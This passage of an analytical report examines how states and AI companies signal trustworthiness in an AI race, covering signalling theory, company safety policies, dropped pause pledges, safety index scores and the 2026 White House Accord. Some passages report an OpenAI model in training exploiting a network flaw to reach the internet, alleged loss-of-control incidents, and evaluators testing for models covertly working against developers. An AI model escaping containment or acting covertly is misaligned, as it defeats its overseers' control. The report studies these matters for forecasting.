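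Yoder thinks reassurance is possible and suggests that the receiver can make it easier. A declining state can hedge by maintaining limited containment whatever the rising state does, which leaves a hostile state with less to gain from pretending. Suppose trust is worth 15 to a restrained B and 18 to an aggressive one, so an aggressive B would send any signal that a restrained B would. If A keeps some of its chip controls in every case, trust might be worth only 13 to a restrained B and 10 to an aggressive one, and only a restrained B would send a signal that costs 12.

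Yoder also suggests that a declining state could withdraw from a region, so that a hostile rival has less reason to hide its aims. In an AI race, this might mean giving up part of a lead to see what the rival does with the gain, a risk few governments would take.

### Gorbachev's concessions

In a 2000 article and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd used the end of the Cold War to show how reassurance can succeed. In his theory, each side is unsure whether the other prefers to cooperate or to exploit its cooperation. A trustworthy state can prove itself by making a concession that it can bear but that an exploiter would find too damaging.

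Mikhail Gorbachev sent several costly signals. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Soviet troops left Afghanistan by February 1989. Later that year he let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

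An aggressive Soviet leadership would have lost much more from the concessions in Europe than a restrained one. An invasion of Western Europe would have depended on tanks and friendly governments in Eastern Europe. A leadership that mainly wanted security and a smaller military budget also gave up some protection, but had less use for an invasion force.

American officials changed their minds gradually. In January 1989, after the troop cuts were announced, the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over, and the Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy. Events in Eastern Europe later that year were much more convincing. A forecaster should therefore expect a suspicious government to trust a rival only after the rival makes several concessions that involve major sacrifices.

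The concessions may reveal less about Gorbachev's preferences than Kydd's account implies. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued around the same time that economic decline left Soviet leaders with few alternatives. If an aggressive leadership in the same position would have made the same cuts, the cuts were poor evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. They still made the West safer, because they reduced what any Soviet leader could do militarily.

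The case is a poor model for a leader in AI, because the Soviet Union was in decline. Yoder notes that a declining state's future intentions worry others less, since it will be less able to act on them. An aggressive Soviet leader had no approaching breakthrough to wait for, but an aggressive AI leader might have one. Gorbachev's most important concession was also hard to reverse, because the new governments of Eastern Europe did not want Soviet tanks back, whereas a developer that pauses a training run can restart it the next month.

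### Whether great powers can know each other's intentions

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever be confident that their peers mean well. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (winter 2014–15), he argued that outsiders seldom have access to the best evidence, which is what leaders say and write in private. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a state's ideology, weapons, membership of institutions and past behaviour. Rosato thought that benign and malign states could look much the same by these measures. Even if a government discovered a rival's present intentions, it would not know the rival's future ones.

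Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the same journal, *International Security*, a year later. Glaser and Kydd have both developed theories in which costly actions reveal a state's motives. Haas and Owen have studied how ideology shapes the way states judge one another, so they had reason to consider domestic politics more informative than Rosato did.

A government doesn't need to be certain of a rival's intentions to cooperate. In a trust dilemma, the confidence it needs can be as low as 11%. A costly signal that raises its confidence from 50% to 70% may settle what it should do, even though it could still be wrong.

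But if being exploited would be catastrophic, the threshold can exceed 90%, and the kind of evidence Rosato describes will rarely meet it. His argument is therefore strongest where losing would be fatal, as many people think it would be in a race to superintelligence. His point about future intentions is also hard to answer, because a costly signal is evidence of what the sender wants when it sends the signal.

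### Signals from AI companies

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, accepts that nobody can detect a developer's intentions directly. Two companies may publish the same ethical principles, one sincerely and the other to please regulators, and readers can't tell from the text which is which. Even sincere principles may reveal only what the employees who wrote them intend. Whether the company acts on those principles depends on its incentives and on who has power inside it.

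Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, much like Jervis's indices. When a Thomson's gazelle sees a predator, it may leap high, which is difficult unless it is agile. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours. If a signal is easy to fake, a cost can deter fakers instead, provided that honest senders can bear it.

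Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor earlier modelled this with apologies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who had defected could apologise to show that they meant to cooperate in future. Cooperation could evolve despite insincere apologisers if apologies were costly or hard to fake. It also required some players to risk accepting an apology at the start, and all players to meet the same partners often, which rivals in a short AI race may not do.

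Like indices, these signals become less reliable as people learn to manipulate them, and rewarding the signals encourages manipulation. Rosenstock's example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. If regulators are more lenient with companies that publish a good score on a safety test, companies have reason to train for that test and leave out worse results on related ones. A should therefore use several kinds of evidence.

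*Decoding Intentions* compared two signals that companies had sent by early 2023. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, which described the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until other companies released similar products. The CSET report favoured Anthropic's signal. It argued that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned out the system card by pushing competitors to hurry their own products out. The delay counted as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

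Anthropic certainly gave up more by delaying than it would have by publishing a document, and an aggressive company would have been less likely to delay. But Anthropic was small in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. The company also gained a reputation for caution, which helps it recruit researchers who worry about safety.

In April 2026 Anthropic sent both kinds of signal at once. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but restricted the model to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous to release broadly. A less scrupulous company might also have restricted the model, because it could have faced lawsuits and government intervention if customers used it in serious attacks. Observers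 learn more about a company's restraint when it delays a product it could have sold safely and profitably.

### When the sender expects to dominate

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." They doubt that AI will necessarily make such an advantage possible. But a rival may start a preventive war if it believes AI will, so they think the United States would benefit from reassuring it.

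In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to trample the rival.

Let W be what a preventive war would cost the leader, and G what an aggressive leader would gain by trampling its rival. A restrained leader that wins its rival's trust saves W. An aggressive leader saves W and also gets the chance to take G. A sunk cost c would therefore separate them only if

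W + G < c ≤ W,

which is impossible when G is positive. With W = 15 and G = 85, trust is worth 15 to a restrained leader and 100 to an aggressive one, as in the earlier example. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because both types pay them whatever they do with their advantage.

Patell and Guest call this the **power-shift problem**. A signal has to remain credible in a future where the leader is far stronger and probably far richer, so a loss that seems enormous today may be trivial by then.

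Tying hands and reducible costs can work in the model, because the leader incurs a penalty only if it tramples its rival. If the penalty is at least 85, even an aggressive leader does better by leaving the rival alone. Both types will then agree to the penalty in advance to avoid a war. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but either type would leave it alone.

In the model, these signals can separate the types in one unusual case. An aggressive leader may fear that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If it would rather fight at once than accept that risk, and the penalty for trampling is at least W + G, or 100, it will refuse the commitment and thereby reveal its type.

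Breaking a public promise is unlikely to carry a penalty of 85. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need them. Patell and Guest think there would still be some penalty, since the United States might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling the world as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too small to make the promise credible.

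The **type-shift problem** is that a restrained leader may become aggressive, either because new people take office or because power changes those who hold it. If p is the chance that this happens before the leader gains its advantage, the rival stays at peace only if

p ≤ (rival's cost of war) / (rival's loss from being trampled).

If the rival would lose 15 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a 15% chance of a change. A 5% chance each year adds up to about 14% after three years and 19% after four, so a leader that needs four years to build its system would no longer reassure its rival. If the war would probably turn nuclear and the rival would lose 80 from it, the rival would tolerate a much higher chance. Fear of war would then keep the peace, and the leader's signals would contribute little.

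Patell and Guest also apply this formula to commitments backed by penalties, but a penalty that would stop an aggressive leader should also stop a restrained one that turns aggressive. The problem returns only if a later leader values domination more than the penalty was designed to deter, or finds a way to avoid the penalty.

A rival is easier to reassure when it doubts that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it aggressively against others. The overall risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%, below the 15% that the rival can tolerate. If progress in AI raises the first two estimates to 90% each, the risk rises to 49%. To bring it back to 15%, the United States would have to convince its rival that the chance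 of aggression was only about 19%.

Signals of good intentions are most useful early, while the rival is still uncertain. Patell and Guest suggest some that the United States could begin soon, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Even these signals can backfire, since a rival might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready.

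### Commitments beyond the sender's reach

A commitment can survive the prospect of a decisive advantage if the sender would still lose something valuable by breaking it, or could not break it at all. Patell and Guest describe several such commitments, most of which depend on technology that does not yet exist.

Under an **escrow** arrangement, the leader hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it attacks a rival. Money is a poor choice because a country with powerful AI may soon have plenty of it. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the leader can also wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which the United States could house in a country it doesn't control and use remotely as long as it didn't attack. If it did, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive leader might try to capture the chips before the host could act, but it would then have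 to strike the host and its rival at the same time.

The leader could also agree to **automatic degradation**, in which launching a first strike would trigger the loss of important assets at home. For example, a system that detected the strike might cut power to the leader's military data centres. The "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that rule, a complaint of serious non-compliance restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful state to block, but a false alarm, whether accidental or caused by an adversary, could disable the leader's defences.

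Other measures, which Patell and Guest call **foreclosure guarantees**, would take away the ability to attack. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to recognise an attack even when their owner or an enemy was trying to deceive them, and they would reassure nobody if the owner also kept a large arsenal of ordinary weapons. A weapon that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

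The leader could also build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or that refuse to help with an attack. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with a model's weights can remove them cheaply. Such a system might still contribute to ordinary research that later produces a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Locking those limits into every later generation would also be dangerous, because developers might then be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

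The rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about are safe and that the leader has no others. Ruling out hidden systems would probably require the leader to let outsiders track much of the computing power on its territory. Neither the United States nor China has accepted this kind of intrusive monitoring, so the commitments that would best hold up if one side gained a decisive advantage are also among the least likely to be made.

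A leader's refusal to accept inspections or arms limits is only weak evidence of aggression, because a restrained leader may also refuse, to protect secrets or to avoid weakening the country against third parties. If 70% of aggressive leaders and 50% of restrained ones would refuse, a refusal should raise a rival's estimate of the probability that the leader is aggressive from 20% to 26%. The rival could learn more by offering a narrower, reciprocal limit, such as keeping a particular class of weapon out of both countries' airspace, because a restrained leader would have fewer reasons to refuse it.

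## What AI companies' commitments and conduct show

AI companies leave evidence of how they would behave under an agreement, even though they don't vote at the United Nations or join alliances as states do. The leading developers publish policies on when they would hold a system back. Several groups have scored how well the companies keep these promises, and in 2026 some companies had to choose between caution and money.

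Companies, unlike states, also answer to investors who can withhold funds, courts that can impose fines, and researchers who can resign and join a rival. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI has published a document on how it meets this law and the European Union's code of practice. Obeying a law reveals less about a developer's preferences than voluntary restraint does, but the law still applies when the managers change. However, the penalty has to be large enough to deter violations, and a company with billions in revenue could easily afford California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

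### What safety policies say about rivals

Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

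The clause drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The clause's conditions have some value to other developers, who would learn from an announcement that OpenAI's standards had changed. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account more quietly, because the conditions don't apply when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In making that judgement, the group weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

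Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets fewer conditions. If a model could help people do severe harm, DeepMind considers whether its safeguards make the remaining risk of a public release acceptable, taking into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Under the framework's reasoning, one more release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. DeepMind may also judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The framework doesn't require DeepMind to do better than a careless rival or to announce that it has relied on one. The rule is stricter for models that could automate AI research. Rivals' safeguards are not among the listed considerations for releasing these models, though they still count when DeepMind judges its security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework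 v3.1*, a newsletter's review, calls the framework's governance section thin and says that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the company's promise to delay depend on its rivals. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
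- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything.

Neither promise covers the situation most likely to produce a race. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. It has promised no delay in that case, because it has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but a rival can't hold it to that. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress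 has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current text examined | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| What a rival's conduct can change | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Whether DeepMind finds a risk acceptable | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay |
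| Evidence needed | Rigorous confirmation | No set standard | Clear or strong evidence about all relevant competitors |
| Minimum standard | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | Security can match that of similar models | Anthropic's own plans, without a general promise to delay |
| Public explanation | An announcement of the change | None specific to rivals | A published analysis if comparison with rivals helps justify going ahead |

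If every developer had OpenAI's clause and kept to it, nobody could use it first, because only a careless release by someone else can trigger it. Each company's restraint therefore depends on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a developer releases one. A company with a competitor clause might weaken its safeguards 60% of the time after that, and 10% of the time otherwise. Its overall chance of doing so is

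0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25%.

A forecaster who relied on the company's conduct in years when no rival had done this would estimate 10%. One careless release could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards at about the same time, so a forecaster should not treat their decisions as independent.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

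Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February and dropped the pledge. It described the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In terms of the trust dilemma, the company had decided that its payoff from holding back alone was very low.

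Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy yet. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. He also describes a worry that other developers have less reason to make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

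*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, defends it. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant its promise to depend on others.

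Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, so it may have broken no rule, but that right also meant the old pledge did little to constrain the company. The pledge lasted 29 months. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish a revision on or before the day it takes effect, so rivals could get no warning. Even the four months' notice that Finke proposes for a treaty would give them much more time.

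Dropping the pledge is only weak evidence about Anthropic's disposition, because its competitors made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Since these companies have different owners, shared pressure is a more likely cause than similar dispositions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets these retreats as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

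Suppose 90% of companies that would exploit an agreement would also drop a unilateral pledge of restraint, as would 60% of companies that would keep an agreement. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so learning that a company dropped its pledge raises the estimated probability of defection from 20% to 27%. A forecaster should hesitate to go higher, since a company that gave up restraint because it distrusted its rivals might keep an agreement that bound them too. If Anthropic refused a verified agreement that covered all its main competitors, its stated reason would no longer explain its conduct.

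### Scores for keeping promises

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and research, and nine others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

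A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might disclose little to avoid helping thieves, while one with mediocre security could raise its score by describing it in detail. The commitments were also fairly shallow, so even OpenAI's 83% is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise that threatened its position. The study provides no evidence about xAI or the Chinese developers, which never made these commitments.

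At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risks by February 2025, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 developers with a published policy while Anthropic's May 2025 policy was still current. All 12 were among the 20 companies that had made the promise by then, so months after the deadline, 60% of those companies had a published policy. This figure doesn't reflect how thorough the policies were.

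The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also tracked the Seoul promises, reviewed what some companies had published. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It said it would finish the policy within three months, but missed that deadline and published a revised version in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document and published one about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. Google thus used ambiguity about what counts as a release, as a state might with the word "deploy".

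The AI Safety Index of July 2026 is the most recent of these assessments. The Future of Life Institute collected benchmark results, company documents, survey replies and other evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

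| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
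| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but taking part is also one of the indicators, so companies lose marks for not answering. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

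The companies can also prepare for the grading, because the institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition and they know roughly which documents will earn marks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The scores also don't directly measure willingness to keep an agreement, and Anthropic came first in the same edition that criticised it for dropping its pledge.

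The index is more useful for identifying the developers likely to trigger the competitor clauses. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure by which crossing a danger threshold would affect a release. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework. Of the three, only Z.ai broke a promise by not publishing one, since it had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so their lack of a framework is weaker evidence of whether they keep their commitments.

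### Caution that cost something in 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in a network setting to get limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a company statement, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

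A company intending to race might well have paused too. A model that escapes its controls can damage its owner's systems and bring lawsuits, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The pause was also short, at eleven days. Suppose 80% of cooperative companies and 50% of exploiters would have paused in this position. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, which lowers a 20% estimate of defection to about 14%. A pause of several months with no recent accident to explain it would be much stronger evidence of cooperation.

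Continuing precautions may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. If that applied to all its work, OpenAI would need 120 units of computing power to do what 100 did before, so it would lose a sixth of its capacity, or two months a year. An exploiter would have more reason to avoid this loss than to avoid a short pause. But it could also claim to keep the monitoring and then reduce it, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

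OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. OpenAI admits that such measures slow its releases. If it publishes the documents, outsiders can compare their dates with the dates of its models.

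OpenAI's rules have not always kept up with its models. The Preparedness Framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, for its hacking ability, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. Constantin had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, which is weaker than promising to, and a company set on racing could have avoided the Critical label and the extra safeguards it requires. But the label also advertised how capable the model was.

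Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is good evidence that the company will give up revenue to keep some of its stated limits, because an unscrupulous company would have wanted both the money and the government's goodwill. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act in a race, since the company gave up no training time, and a developer can refuse to build weapons and still try to reach superintelligence first. The limits are also narrower than they may sound. After reports that an American strike had killed about 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

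Sometimes a government decides whether a company can keep a model on the market. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. An observer who knew only that Anthropic had withdrawn a profitable product would have taken the withdrawal as a sign of restraint.

**Outside evaluators.** ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and staff discussions where their work needs it. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

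These evaluators will study OpenAI's models, not its managers' intentions. But during months inside the company they might notice a large undeclared training run, so an exploiter would have reason to keep them out. OpenAI's consent is less informative because it chose the evaluators and agreed to the arrangement under political pressure. If OpenAI later removed an evaluator that had found a problem, or stopped it from publishing, that would be a serious warning.

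Anthropic's policy sets useful standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish concerns about its conduct. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

ITPro lists the breach of an Australian government website among several admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. An exploiter would prefer to stay silent, but would confess if it expected the victim to find out. It is therefore more useful to measure how long a company waits to tell the victim after discovering a breach, and whether it does so before anyone else could have exposed it. A delay of days may only mean that engineers are still investigating, but managers who know the facts and wait for months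 are probably protecting the company.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide better evidence. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court confirmed that number and OpenAI had, for example, reported 60 of the incidents before anyone asked, other developers could use that 75% rate to judge how much it would report under an agreement.

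On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI has already paid for extensive monitoring, so this rule might burden its rivals more than itself, and a developer intent on racing could support it for that reason.

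OpenAI also said that it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, although rivals could learn from the figures. This gives outsiders something to check. But if a limit on perplexity took effect, a developer close to the limit would want its model to look less capable and could test it on unusually difficult text. Someone else would therefore have to choose the text and run the test.

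### What outsiders can check under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of oversight that the companies promised:

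1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team verifies that those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and none of these layers requires a company to stop a training run or wait for a rival. A company that intends to race could sign the Accord while giving up little, and might hope that signing would prevent stricter laws.

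The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

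Outsiders can check whether each company has announced its process and named an auditor. They can't tell whether the standards are demanding unless the company publishes them, and they can't tell whether the auditor saw everything it needed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

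How much the Accord reveals about each company depends on what the company was doing before. OpenAI and Anthropic already had internal controls and outside testers, so the Accord requires little change from them and reveals little. xAI would have to change more, and if it hired a respected auditor and published the findings, that would be fair evidence that it had become more cautious. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators also support its commitments under the Accord. A forecaster who has already counted those agreements should not count OpenAI's compliance with the audit requirement as separate evidence.

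Other laws may give the Accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit would be taking a legal risk. The commission is investigating several AI developers, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. Open Magazine reports that Washington is also considering whether to make the Accord binding. If it did, companies would comply more reliably, but their compliance would be weaker evidence of their own preferences.

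### Owners, investors and staff

A safety promise is more credible if someone inside the company can enforce it against the managers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, can choose most of the board. Both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous. A company looking for an excuse to defect would not want to need that approval. However, nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen the trust stop a model that the managers wanted to release.

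A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. In November 2023, staff forced the board to take back the chief executive it had dismissed, which showed that a board can have legal powers that it cannot use in practice. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

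Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. Either man could order a long pause, accepting losses that other shareholders would refuse, or end one overnight, so a forecast about either company depends unusually heavily on one person.

For predicting what Chinese developers will do, the government matters more than the owners. The institute thinks that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, their conduct under an agreement would depend mainly on what Beijing ordered, and studying DeepSeek's managers would add little to a forecast about China.

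Financial pressure can make a company defect even if it meant to keep its commitments. Suppose a developer loses $2 billion a month, has $10 billion in cash and can't raise more until it releases its next model. It will run out of money in five months, so it can't keep a six-month pause even if its managers want to. A company like Google, which can pay for AI research from its other businesses, doesn't have this problem. Rivals can estimate from a company's accounts how long its money will last, and should compare that with the length of any pause it has promised.

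Going public has mixed effects. A company preparing to list its shares wants to show investors fast growth, so a delay does more harm in the months beforehand. But the company must also describe its risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so false statements about safety are riskier there than in a blog post. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Meta and Google's parent company have been public for many years, so outsiders can regularly read their accounts.

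Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team working on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but press reports after his departure said that the team never received that much. Insiders can know about such a failure long before the public does, and their complaints are more credible when they stand to lose something by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

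Researchers also leave for better pay or to found companies, so departures are informative only if safety researchers leave much more often than their colleagues. Annual departure rates of 30% for safety researchers and 28% for other researchers would not be informative, but rates of 40% and 15% would be a reason to ask why. A company can hide the reasons by stopping former staff from talking. The institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, while Anthropic promises in its policy that no such agreement will prevent staff from raising safety concerns. Silence from former Meta staff is therefore less reassuring than silence from former Anthropic staff.

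The directions and the ease of faking in this table are judgements.

| Indicator | Evidence | Direction | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
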